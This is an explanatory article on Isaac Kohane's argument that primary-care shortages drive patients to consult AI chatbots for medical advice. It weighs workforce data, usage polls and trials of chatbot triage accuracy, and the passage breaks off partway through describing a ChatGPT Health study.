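# Isaac Kohane on patients using chatbots for medical advice when doctors are scarce

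## Isaac Kohane and the shortage of primary care

Isaac "Zak" Kohane is a physician and computer scientist who chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School. He is also the founding editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*, a 2023 offshoot of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that covers artificial intelligence in clinical medicine. Since 2023 he has argued in a book, articles and interviews that patients will take medical advice from chatbots whatever hospitals and regulators decide, because many patients cannot get a doctor. These chatbots are conversational versions of large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text after training on large amounts of it. His argument starts from the condition of primary care, the first and continuing point of contact with medicine, which is provided by family doctors, general internists, paediatricians, and the nurses and assistants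 who work with them.

### Career and ties to the AI industry

Kohane grew up in Geneva and studied biology at Brown University, where he took a computer science class in 1977. Medical school shocked him because he had expected a science and found something closer to an art, he told Artur Olesch (2026) in *One Med-AI Won't Fit All*. He interrupted medical school for a few years to do a doctorate in medical AI under Peter Szolovits of MIT, and received it from Boston University in 1987. Szolovits then told him to finish his clinical training because doctors paid little attention to computer scientists. Kohane trained in paediatrics and went into endocrinology, the medicine of hormones, partly for its feedback loops. Over the years he saw fewer patients and did more research, and the research led to the Harvard department.

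Kohane was not an early enthusiast for using AI in patient care. When the leaders of the *New England Journal of Medicine* first asked him to start an AI journal, around 2019, he refused because he thought the papers of the time would interest AI researchers more than practising doctors. The journalist Carey Goldberg, who had known him for about 25 years, used to phone him when she wanted someone to explain what was wrong with a scientific claim.

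In October 2022, some weeks before the public saw ChatGPT, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, contacted Kohane about GPT-4, a secret, unreleased LLM from OpenAI. Lee had obtained clearance from the top of Microsoft to show it to him. Kohane tried it on hard cases from his specialty, including a newborn with ambiguous genitals. GPT-4 proposed a scan, then hormone tests, and Kohane gave it the results at each step until it reached a rare molecular diagnosis, 11-hydroxylase deficiency. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*, an interview from spring 2023, he said he would be surprised if one doctor in a hundred could do that. He had also seen the model make things up.

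Lee, Goldberg and Kohane published *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond* in 2023. They wrote most of it when only a small circle of people had used GPT-4, so their claims about patients and clinics were largely forecasts. In the book, Kohane judged that the model performed better than many doctors he had observed. He also held that, for the foreseeable future, a person needed to check its output before anyone acted on it.

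The book had close ties to the companies concerned. Lee works for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI and a seller of AI software to hospitals, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the foreword. Lee also hosted the 2025 Microsoft Research podcast in which Kohane set out his views on the shortage most fully. These ties don't make Kohane wrong, and in the same podcast he warned that companies would build business plans around steering medical AI towards their own revenue. But his early impressions of GPT-4 came from privileged access, and outsiders could not check them at the time. Governments count doctors, so his claims about the supply of doctors are easier to test.

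### The claim that primary care is failing

In 2023, Kohane mentioned the shortage in passing, telling The Cognitive Revolution that patients were "increasingly bereft of primary care support" and in desperation used whatever sources they could find. By July 2024 he was putting the point more strongly. Shaywitz (2024), in *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes*, reports a conversation with the physician and podcaster Peter Attia in which Kohane described asking at medical schools who planned to enter primary care. "Almost nobody," he said, and he concluded that primary care "is disappearing in the United States".

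In the 2025 podcast, Kohane said that people with real health problems now routinely turned to AI, and did so more often "because medicine is failing". He said this "did not come up enough in our book", though he allowed that medicine had perhaps become more fragile in the two years since the book came out. His evidence was mostly local. He said that Boston's largest healthcare system had closed all its primary care practices, and that even residents (doctors in training) at Massachusetts General Hospital could not find a primary care doctor for themselves. Patients who faced a six-month wait photographed a rash and asked a chatbot what it was likely to be. Some Harvard professors avoided the shortage by paying a private "concierge" doctor at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

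The "closed" practices had stopped taking new patients, but people already on a doctor's list kept that doctor. Kohane also left out this qualification in 2024, when he told Attia that Mass General and Brigham were not seeing primary care patients. Shaywitz added the word "new" in brackets.

Kohane said specialists are also in short supply. His own field, paediatric endocrinology, fills only half its training places each year, which he attributed to long training, hard work and comparatively poor pay. He repeated this in an interview with Doug Flora for an oncology summit in December 2025, and said the same was true of many paediatric subspecialties. He also said Britain and France have similar problems, to show that American fee-for-service medicine was not the whole cause, but he gave no figures for either country.

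### What the official figures show

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that tracks the American health workforce, expects the country to be short 70,610 full-time primary care physicians by 2038 (*State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025*, 2025). Supply would then meet 80% of demand nationally and 61% outside metropolitan areas. About 92 million people, 27% of the population, already live in places that HRSA designates as short of primary care. Their number grew by about 21% during 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Primary care provider gaps ranked by state* (2026).

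These numbers support the trend Kohane describes more than his wording. HRSA expects the ratio of primary care physicians to population to stay almost level, at 82.1 full-time equivalents per 100,000 people in 2023 and 81.9 in 2038. The physicians are therefore not disappearing, but an ageing population needs more of them, and many are near retirement. The projection is also uncertain. A year earlier, HRSA's *State of the Primary Care Workforce* (2024) forecast a shortage of 87,150 by 2037, nearly a quarter higher than the newer figure.

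Much of the current shortage comes from how physicians are distributed. HRSA calculates that 15,628 more physicians in the right places would remove every current shortage designation, which is under 5% of the 340,319 now working. It also projects a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners in 2038, slightly more than the projected shortage of physicians. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are non-physician clinicians, trained to diagnose and treat patients without a medical degree. HRSA says only that they may relieve the shortage "to some degree", since their training and autonomy differ from a physician's.

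In 2024, 16.8% of American adults had no one they considered a personal doctor or other healthcare provider, according to federal survey data in Becker's Hospital Review's *States ranked by percentage of adults with no personal physician* (2025). Mykyta and Weeks (2026), in *Source of Usual Health Care for Adults Age 18 and Older*, drew on a differently worded question and found that 90.3% of adults had a place they usually went when sick. For 77.5% of adults, that place was a doctor's office or health centre. The rest of the 90.3% mostly relied on urgent care centres and clinics in shops. Some of the gap between the two surveys probably exists because a person can have a usual place to go but no doctor who knows them.

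In a May 2026 poll of 1,006 adults, 71% of those under 30 had a primary care doctor, compared with 97% of those aged 65 and over, according to HealthDay's *Young adults missing out on having a primary care clinician, annual checkups* (2026).

Kohane claims that care fails even where medical resources are most plentiful, which makes Massachusetts the harder test. By HRSA's count, the state has 147.4 primary care physicians per 100,000 people, compared with 101.0 nationally, and only 10.3% of its adults lack a personal doctor. On those two measures, a primary care crisis in Boston looks unlikely.

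Yet Massachusetts residents report a shortage, a contradiction the state's Health Policy Commission examined in January 2025. According to its report *A Dire Diagnosis* (2025), Massachusetts had the most physicians per head of any state and the third-most primary care physicians, but the fifth-lowest share of physicians working in primary care. Only one in seven new physicians entered the field in 2021. In 2022, Boston had the second-longest wait for a new-patient physical among fifteen metropolitan areas. The average was 40 days, according to The Boston Globe's *Massachusetts has a problem with primary care access* (2025). That is far short of six months, but a average wait can't include offices that won't give a date.

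Access to care has worsened further, according to the newest state data, from the Center for Health Information and Analysis (CHIA). In 2025, 43.1% of residents had difficulty getting necessary care, up from 41.2% in 2023, and 30% had difficulty getting primary care, according to CHIA's *2026 Primary Care in Massachusetts* (2026). The share who had a preventive visit in the past year fell from 81.3% to 75.1%. But 87.5% still had a usual source of care, so at least three in ten residents had trouble getting necessary care despite having a usual source of it.

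The access gap, the difference between the medical advice people need and what they can get in time and afford, is wide in Massachusetts. Most people in it can see a doctor, but only after a long wait, while a younger minority has no doctor at all. Kohane's examples don't separate these two situations. Whether a chatbot helps has to be judged against a different alternative in each, because a person with an appointment in six weeks has something to lose by cancelling it.

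The commission blamed low payment and administrative work for the shortage. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays physicians three to five times as much for common procedures as for the thinking and talking that fill a primary care visit. Family doctors averaged $281,000 in 2024 and orthopaedic surgeons $564,000, by HRSA's figures. *Statutory Deliverable #7* (Massachusetts Primary Care Access, Delivery, and Payment Task Force, 2026) records members' frustration that the state's two largest health systems run no family medicine residency. These causes suggest that Boston's shortage results largely from how hospitals and insurers spend money, and that it could be reversed. Kohane, whose argument is about what patients do while the shortage lasts, would probably agree. He told Attia that medicine has a surplus of doctors in a few popular, well-paid fields and almost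 none where prevention happens.

### Ten practices and an app

KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* describes Tammy MacDonald, a director of adult education in her late forties with private insurance, whose doctor died suddenly in August 2025. She needed blood pressure medication and a follow-up after a breast cancer scare. She called ten practices near her home in Westwood, outside Boston. None was taking new patients, though a few offered her a doctor in a year and a half or two years.

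Mass General Brigham, the state's largest hospital chain, had told MacDonald in a letter that no primary care provider in its network had room for new in-person patients. The letter ended with a link to Care Connect, a service the hospital chain launched that September with software from the company K Health. A patient types in the problem and answers an AI agent's questions for about ten minutes. The software sends a doctor a summary with a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan, and the doctor sees the patient by video. MacDonald had an appointment within a day or two.

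Twelve doctors around the country staffed the service remotely, day and night, and by mid-December each was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. When MacDonald signed on in September, she was one of about 15,000 Mass General Brigham patients without a primary care provider, and the number grew as doctors left for rival networks. The hospital sends patients elsewhere if they need a physical examination or emergency care, but lets patients keep a remote doctor permanently, including for diabetes or depression. Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford, would limit the tool's use more. He considers it safest for urgent complaints such as rashes and urinary infections, and thinks people with several chronic illnesses need a human who sees them regularly. Still, he would rather patients got care this way, if it can be safe, "than not get care at all".

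There is little evidence on the quality of AI medical advice. In a small study that K Health paid for, researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, compared several hundred AI recommendations with those of physicians. The AI was slightly better at spotting critical warning signs and following guidelines, but the physicians were better at adjusting their advice as they talked with the patient.

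Some of the hospital's doctors object to this approach. Mass General Brigham has pledged $400 million to primary care over five years, including the Care Connect contract, whose price it will not disclose. Michael Barnett, an internist there who is helping to organise a doctors' union, called the service "a band-aid for a broken system". He and his colleagues want more of the money to go on pay and recruitment. Their complaint points to a weakness in any argument that uses the shortage of doctors to justify the software. If a hospital can meet the shortage with software, it has less reason to end the shortage, and the poor care that everyone compares the software with becomes permanent. The hospital denies that it is replacing in-person care and says that the pledge also pays for keeping and hiring physicians.

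### The argument in outline

Care Connect still depends on doctors' time. MacDonald usually spoke to a remote doctor, though once, before getting travel vaccinations, she dealt only with the chatbot. Kohane is mainly concerned with general-purpose chatbots on phones, which work without a doctor and so are not limited by doctors' time.

Kohane argues that people will use chatbots because care is hard to get, and that no institution is in a position to stop them. He said in Few & Far Between's *Episode 69* that his friends and patients already do so "because they cannot actually get to their doctors". Every study of a treatment or tool needs a comparator, something to measure it against. Kohane argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that the fair comparator for a chatbot is the care its users would otherwise receive, rather than an ideal doctor with time to talk whom they were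 never going to see.

If patients are going to use chatbots for medical advice anyway, the medical profession still has to make that use safe and keep the advice in the patient's interest. Kohane calls the second task alignment, meaning shaping a model's answers towards particular values or interests, whether a patient's, a hospital's or an insurer's. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports his warning that without an early decision on what ethical medical AI looks like, the tools may end up serving insurers and administrators. Patients with no other source of advice would be the least able to notice if this happened.

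## Why Kohane expects patients to use chatbots whatever institutions decide

Few patients had tried a chatbot when Kohane began predicting that they would take medical advice from one. He first expected this because patients needed advice, and later also because of the habits of hospitals and doctors.

### How the prediction developed

In his spring 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kohane compared chatbots with "Dr. Google", or searching the web for one's symptoms. He said people kept searching, even though many of the sites they reached were bogus, because they had no good enough way to get expert advice. He thought a chatbot would serve them much better, so long as they eventually talked to a doctor. He also expected resistance from people who profit by controlling medical information. A surgeon, for example, would not be happy to lose a patient because a chatbot had suggested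 alternatives to the operation.

In *The promises and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence in medicine*, a PBS broadcast of 20 May 2023 by Yang, Corkery and Zahn, Kohane said that patients were already using "highly imperfect" chatbots because the need was so great. He thought people would use them partly to decide whether to see a doctor at all, and he advised against doing anything risky on a chatbot's word alone.

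Kohane went further in Harvard Political Review's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, where he called direct use by patients the biggest potential use of AI in medicine. The interview probably dates from early 2024, since the interviewer mentions that Harvard's new doctoral track in medical AI had recently closed its first round of applications. Kohane admitted that he knew of some interesting successes but did not know whether chatbots had helped or harmed patients in the thousands of other cases. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, judged that medicine still knew "next to nothing" about patients who use chatbots this way.

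In July 2024 Kohane told Peter Attia that a person who can either wait months for a doctor or use a powerful tool now will use the tool. "It's better than no doctor for sure. And maybe better," Shaywitz quotes him as saying. In that remark he did not repeat his 2023 condition that the patient eventually talk to a doctor. A year later, in Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he called such use routine.

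Kohane used his strongest wording in February 2026, when he said that LLMs "have become patients' first stop for medical advice". He was quoted in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a Mount Sinai press release about other people's research. His claim goes beyond the evidence. In a poll that month by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, 68% from a search engine and 32% from an AI tool. KFF did not ask which they consulted first, but about two thirds had not consulted an AI tool at all.

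### Slow hospitals and busy doctors

Kohane expects patients to use chatbots because they need advice and can get it free, hospitals are too slow to offer them something better, and doctors are too overworked to make up for it.

Kohane told Attia that large American hospitals are averse to risk because they take in a lot of money and keep very little of it. In the 2025 podcast he discussed trials in which AI drafted replies to patients' messages. The drafts were friendlier and more detailed than doctors' own, but it wasn't clear that they saved time once a doctor had reviewed them. Kohane said every such use would need institutional review, which would make it hard for hospitals to move fast. In a December 2025 lecture at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, he warned against governance discussions that last for years. He said hospitals had been more comfortable using AI for billing and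 administration, and that most of their clinical uses were still pilots.

He also said that hospitals adopt new technology only when someone forces them to or when it immediately brings in income, though he named one exception himself. Hospitals have quickly taken up software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note. They pay for it even though they can't bill for it, because doctors like it so much. Mass General Brigham's Care Connect is a second exception, and it is meant for the patients Kohane worries about. So hospitals can move fast when their doctors want a tool or the doctor shortage gets bad enough.

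Kohane told Attia about a mother whose child had symptoms that several doctors could not explain. The mother typed the symptoms into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord, and a scan confirmed it. Attia asked whether it was surprising that none of the doctors had tried this. Kohane replied that most clinicians he knew lacked the "Google Reflex", the instinct to look up a puzzling finding. He blamed their workload, which he said was turning them into data entry clerks.

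By 2025 he was describing doctors who consulted AI all the time on their own phones. Sara Murray, who leads AI at the University of California, San Francisco's health system, said in the same podcast series that she gives ChatGPT her complex cases during rounds and asks what else to consider. Speaking at Mount Sinai, Kohane said that many doctors used OpenEvidence, an AI-powered medical search engine, without their hospitals seeing or supervising it. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of physicians using AI for at least one purpose rose from 38% in 2023 to more than 80% in 2026. These figures include approved uses, and much of the work is clerical. In 2024, when the share was 66%, only 12% used AI to help with a diagnosis, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

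Kohane's two descriptions of doctors may both be accurate, since a chatbot can suit someone who never had time to search. Doctors' unapproved use of AI also supports his prediction that patients will use chatbots whatever institutions decide, because a hospital that can't control which AI its own doctors consult has even less control over patients at home.

### Patients' access to their own records

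Good medical advice depends on the patient's history, and hospitals hold most of it. Kohane told Attia that hospitals make these records hard to extract because "they're keeping you captive". But patients have a legal right to their data. Kohane pointed to Apple Health, which by his account works with 800 hospitals and can put key records on the phones of tens of millions of Americans. He predicted that within ten years at least one company would use this right to collect records, clean them up with AI and offer advice alongside human professionals, but he did not want to underestimate the medical establishment's ability to "squish threats".

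Part of Kohane's forecast came true in less than two years. By March 2026, several technology companies had launched health chatbots that users could connect to their records, though without the human professionals he had predicted. KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health in the past year had given it personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. They make up 13% of all adults.

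The right to records also gives people a reason to consult a chatbot. A decade ago American doctors did not have to release their visit notes, but now patients must get access as soon as the notes are available, according to Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. Test results can arrive before the doctor has explained them, and 28% of the AI users KFF surveyed called this a major reason for asking a chatbot.

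Bypassing the hospital carries risks. In *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*, Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026) warn of privacy violations and discrimination when patients upload whole records, and 77% of adults told KFF they were concerned about privacy.

### How many people use chatbots, and why

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about healthcare every day. The Mount Sinai press release applies this figure to ChatGPT Health, a separate product launched that month, but OpenAI reported it for ChatGPT as a whole. In an OpenAI survey, three in five American adults said they had used AI for health in the past three months.

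Independent polls found a much lower share. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% ever used chatbots for health, close to KFF's 32%. The venture fund Rock Health found that use doubled from 16% in 2024 to 32% in December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. Kohane was right that people would use chatbots for health without waiting for hospitals.

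The evidence is weaker for Kohane's explanation of why patients use chatbots. KFF asked people who had used AI for health in the past year for their major reasons. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a late-2025 Gallup survey that asked people who had done so in the past 30 days whether each reason applied.

| Reason | KFF | West Health |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted quick answers | 65% | 71% |
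| Curious about what AI would say | – | 67% |
| Wanted to look things up before seeing a doctor | 41% | 59% |
| Preferred privacy, or felt embarrassed | 36% | 18% |
| Could not afford a doctor | 19% | 14% |
| Had no doctor, or could not get an appointment | 18% | 16% |

Lacking a doctor or an appointment is the reason at the centre of Kohane's argument, but fewer than one in five users in KFF's survey called it a major reason. TechTarget adds that another 26% called it a minor reason, which brings the total to 44%. Among users under 30, 38% called it a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

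Wanting a quick answer can also be a sign of scarcity, since people who could see a doctor tomorrow have less need for an immediate answer. The polls can't distinguish this from convenience. An assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told PBS that she didn't have time to see a doctor about something that felt minor. She lacks free time more than access to doctors. Other users have a doctor too rushed to explain things. One person quoted in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, used ChatGPT to fill "the gap between rushed consultations and my need for understanding".

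Two further figures from OpenAI are weak evidence that ChatGPT closes gaps in access. Seven in ten of Americans' health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which the company defines as 8am to 5pm. But those hours leave out 15 of the 24 in a day, and nearly three quarters of the week if clinics close at weekends. The company also counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. It gives no rate per resident, so the count isn't evidence that people there use ChatGPT more than anyone else. Its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to about 555,000, which does not fit the weekly figure. Massachusetts accounts for 937 of those messages, because its residents live near hospitals even when they can't find a primary care doctor.

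Robert Shpiner, an intensive care physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, offers a related explanation in "Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First", a commentary that the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published online on 28 July 2026. He accepts the warnings about inaccurate chatbots but thinks they don't explain the demand. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). He agrees with Kohane on this, but in Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust* he calls chatbots one manifestation of a "bigger disease", distrust of medicine, which he thinks long waits and unanswered messages make worse. Gallup's finding that 21% of recent users said a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past gives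 him some support, and more doctors alone would not win those patients back.

### Whether people without a doctor use chatbots more

If scarcity drives the use of chatbots, people without a doctor should use them more than others. The most direct test is *Association of Primary Care Access with Health-Related ChatGPT Use* (2025), a survey of 2,406 American adults in the summer of 2023. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of using ChatGPT were 44% lower for people with a usual source of primary care than for people without one. This fits Kohane's account well, but the respondents were volunteers from a register for medical research, only 11% of those invited replied, and ChatGPT was then less than a year old.

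The large 2026 polls report use by age, income and insurance, which only roughly indicate whether someone has a doctor, and the results are mixed. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which draws on KFF's poll, reports that 40% of uninsured people used AI for health, compared with 31% of insured people. Mental health accounts for the difference. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, but it found no difference by insurance for physical health. Young adults use chatbots most and are the least likely to have a doctor, but they are also quicker to adopt AI of every kind.

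But lack of access can't be the main cause of chatbot use for health, because use is most common among people with the most access. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. The share was 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with no more than a high school education.

In the Gallup survey, 84% of recent users had also seen a provider, while 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Scarcity therefore explains only some of the use, especially among the young, the poor and people seeking mental health advice. Kohane's prediction is more likely to be right than his explanation for it, because most people who now consult chatbots would probably continue even if Massachusetts found a primary care doctor for every resident.

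### Unequal use

Carey Goldberg, Kohane's co-author, objected in the 2025 podcast that AI was probably making health inequality worse, because the people using it for their health were better-off and better-connected. Kohane agreed but replied that Harvard professors who pay for concierge doctors were already an example of inequity. His reply doesn't answer her objection, because chatbots could still add to any advantage rich people already had. She also seems to be right about who uses chatbots, judging by Pew's income figures.

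Poorer people use chatbots less, but those who do are far more likely to turn to them because they can't afford a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 32% of users earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

It is less clear whether patients benefit equally. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, a survey of 574 people with an average age of 58, found higher use among graduates but also among people with inadequate health literacy, who may find it hardest to spot a mistake. Kohane expects health systems to bring AI into clinical care first in high-end services such as concierge medicine. Well-off patients could then use AI with a doctor's supervision while everyone else uses a chatbot alone.

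### What institutions can still change

Kohane mostly avoids the mistake of treating his forecast that patients will use chatbots as proof that they should. He concludes instead that doctors have a duty to act, and he ended his Mount Sinai lecture by telling the audience that nobody else would lead medical AI in the direction they wanted. Others use the forecast to argue that chatbots can meet a lower standard because they are convenient, but convenience can't make up for bad advice. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to COVID, told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) that it was "absurd" to require these tools to be as good as a physician when they were so much more convenient.

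The forecast also includes little about how people will use chatbots. David Blumenthal, a former president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, told Axios that the United States does not regulate the availability of information, so an outright ban seems unlikely. But companies decide how their chatbots behave. Kohane told the Harvard Political Review that alignment makes it hard, though not impossible, to get GPT to explain how to make a toxin. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Axios that doctors ask for more information when a patient mentions a headache. He said chatbots don't naturally do this, but he expects future consumer versions to.

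Clinics could also change how patients use chatbots. Shpiner would like medical practices to offer patients a chatbot for questions at night and have staff read the conversations over the next day or so, much as emergency department nurses review the previous day's discharges. Staff would then call a patient who had reported, for example, bleeding from one ear.

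## Is a chatbot better than no doctor?

Most people who describe a symptom to a chatbot at night decide alone whether to act on the answer, with no nurse to review the conversation the next day. Kohane judges the chatbot against what these people would have done without it.

### The care people actually have

Kohane's article *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have* appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2024. He told Microsoft Research the next year that it started from the fact that medicine has incredible technology and cures but not much primary care to give patients access to them. He wanted people to compare AI with today's medicine and "not to the medicine we imagine we have". In 2023 he repeated the old joke that whoever graduates last in the class is still called "doctor", and he thought GPT-4 could bring the weaker half of the profession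 much closer to the better half.

Whether a chatbot helps a patient with a rash, Kohane's usual example, depends on what the patient would otherwise do. A chatbot would probably do worse than a good doctor who saw the rash today, examined the skin, asked about new medicines and treated the cause, but the patients Kohane has in mind can't get that appointment. If they have to wait six months, a dangerous rash will have done its damage by then, so for urgent problems the alternative to a chatbot is the patient's own judgement. The appointment is still worth having for a slow-growing skin cancer, and a chatbot's advice does harm if it leads the patient to cancel. Some people in the Gallup survey had skipped visits on AI's advice. The patient could also search the web, which is as quick and cheap as asking a chatbot. Kohane thinks a chatbot is better than searching, but some health sites are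 good.

Kohane adds one condition to his standard, that the AI must not cause a catastrophe. He has in mind a systematic error that nobody notices. His example was a model that set a drug's dose 20% too high, so that complications rose from 1% of patients to 5%. That would be 40 more people with complications in every 1,000 patients, and a doctor who treated only a few of them might never suspect the cause. A chatbot could therefore be better than usual care on average and still not meet his standard.

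### What patients might gain

Kohane expects chatbots to help people decide whether they need a doctor, and to get more out of the visit if they do. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a primary care appointment lasts ten to fifteen minutes and leaves most questions unanswered, and that the next chance to ask may be six months away. A patient who arrives knowing that a medicine may not suit them, or that an operation has alternatives, can use those minutes better. In the Harvard Political Review, he said the aim was to make people "smarter and more effective as patients".

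Chatbots can also catch mistakes in the care people do receive. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford physician, told the Microsoft podcast about a woman whose after-visit summary gave the wrong dose of Tylenol. Daneshjou asked ChatGPT to check the summary, and it found the error. But unlike most patients, Daneshjou could tell that the answer was right, because she already knew the dose was wrong.

In Kohane's most striking case, ChatGPT suggested that a child had tethered cord syndrome. This is weak evidence that a chatbot is better than no doctor, because the family had doctors and got a very good second opinion from ChatGPT. They also needed the medical system again afterwards, since the diagnosis depended on a scan.

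Stories like this spread because they end well. Parents are less likely to tell anyone when a chatbot suggests the wrong rare disease and they pursue it. Kohane has admitted that he doesn't know how the successes compare with the harms, and in 2025 Carey Goldberg complained on the Microsoft podcast that she knew of no academic effort to find out.

### Kohane's safety advice

In May 2023 Kohane told Yang and colleagues that too much trust in these programs was "the absolute pitfall". He doubted they always had common sense, and he was fairly sure patients could not rely on the programs to share their values. He advised patients to use their own common sense as a filter and to look up any authoritative source a chatbot cited, because the programs sometimes made up references. He said he would never do anything at all risky, such as changing a medication, without first checking with a medical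 authority.

This last safeguard assumes that patients can reach a clinician, but Kohane's argument starts with patients who can't. Tammy MacDonald, the patient in the KFF Health News story who called ten practices, needed more blood pressure medication and had no doctor of her own to ask. Without the hospital's remote service, she could have waited a year and a half to ask one. The safeguard also doesn't cover the danger of doing nothing. People recognise that changing medication is risky, but when a chatbot reassures someone with a dangerous rash, staying at home doesn't feel like a decision that needs checking.

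Kohane has also become less careful about the role of the doctor. In 2023 he compared a chatbot with a web search, on the condition that patients eventually talk to a doctor. By 2024 he had dropped that condition and called a chatbot "better than no doctor for sure". It seems easier for a chatbot to improve on nothing than on a web search, but a patient who has only a chatbot has nobody to correct its mistakes. A milder reading is possible, because the patients in Shaywitz's account faced a wait of months and might still have seen a doctor afterward, but "for sure" is too strong even then.

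### How advice can be worse than none

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people have a rash and no doctor. Twenty of them need urgent care, and 12 of those 20 would seek it on their own. Suppose all 1,000 instead ask a chatbot and do what it recommends. If it flags 14 of the 20, two more people get urgent care than before. If it flags only 10, two fewer do, because the chatbot falsely reassures some people who would otherwise have sought care.

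Kohane argues that a chatbot that flags 14 of the 20 should be judged against a baseline of 12. It looks dangerous when compared with a good doctor who saw everyone today, who might catch 19.

People don't always follow advice, and which advice they follow can reverse the result. Suppose the better chatbot's 14 warnings go to 8 of the 12 people who were going to seek care and to 6 of the 8 who were not. If people accept reassurance but ignore warnings, only 8 get care, which is worse than having no chatbot. If they heed warnings but ignore reassurance, 18 get care.

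False alarms matter too. If the chatbot also sends 100 extra people to urgent care who don't need it, the clinics handle 100 unnecessary visits to find two more urgent cases. Where doctors are scarce, those visits make other patients wait longer.

### Trials against what people do already

An Oxford trial came close to testing Kohane's comparison between a chatbot and no doctor, and its results pose a problem for his argument. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right response to each. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them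 to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. They collected 600 responses from each group.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming at least one relevant condition. All four groups tended to think their cases were less urgent than the doctors did.

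Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversations between users and models. When the researchers read 30 transcripts closely, they found that 16 users had left out necessary information in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

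The transcripts also cast doubt on Kohane's hope that common sense would filter out bad answers. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the share was hardly better in the users' final lists, at 38.7%. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that they tested. Better models might ask more questions and give clearer explanations, though the researchers weren't sure that higher test scores would help real users. Nobody in the trial was actually ill. A chatbot that only matches a search engine could still be better than nothing, since people with no source of help might do worse than the control group. But the trial is evidence against Kohane's confident view in 2023 that chatbots were already much better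 than searching the web.

Real patients did better with a more specialised tool. KevinMD's *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a study of patients who used Ada Health's software through Portugal's largest private health network. Before using it, fewer than one in three had chosen an appropriate place to seek care; afterwards, nearly two in three did. This design fits Kohane's standard well, because it compares each patient's choice with the plan they had made unaided. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026), which appears to summarise the same study, reports that patients also felt less uncertain.

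The study appeared in *NEJM AI*, the journal Kohane edits. Its results may not carry over to a general-purpose chatbot, because physicians designed Ada's software to assess symptoms. The patients also belonged to a private health network, so they had somewhere to go when the software's advice was to seek care.

### The alarm over ChatGPT Health

The Mount Sinai research that prompted Kohane's remark about patients' "first stop" tested triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care and where. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health product 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24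 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department at once. Underestimating urgency like this is called under-triage.

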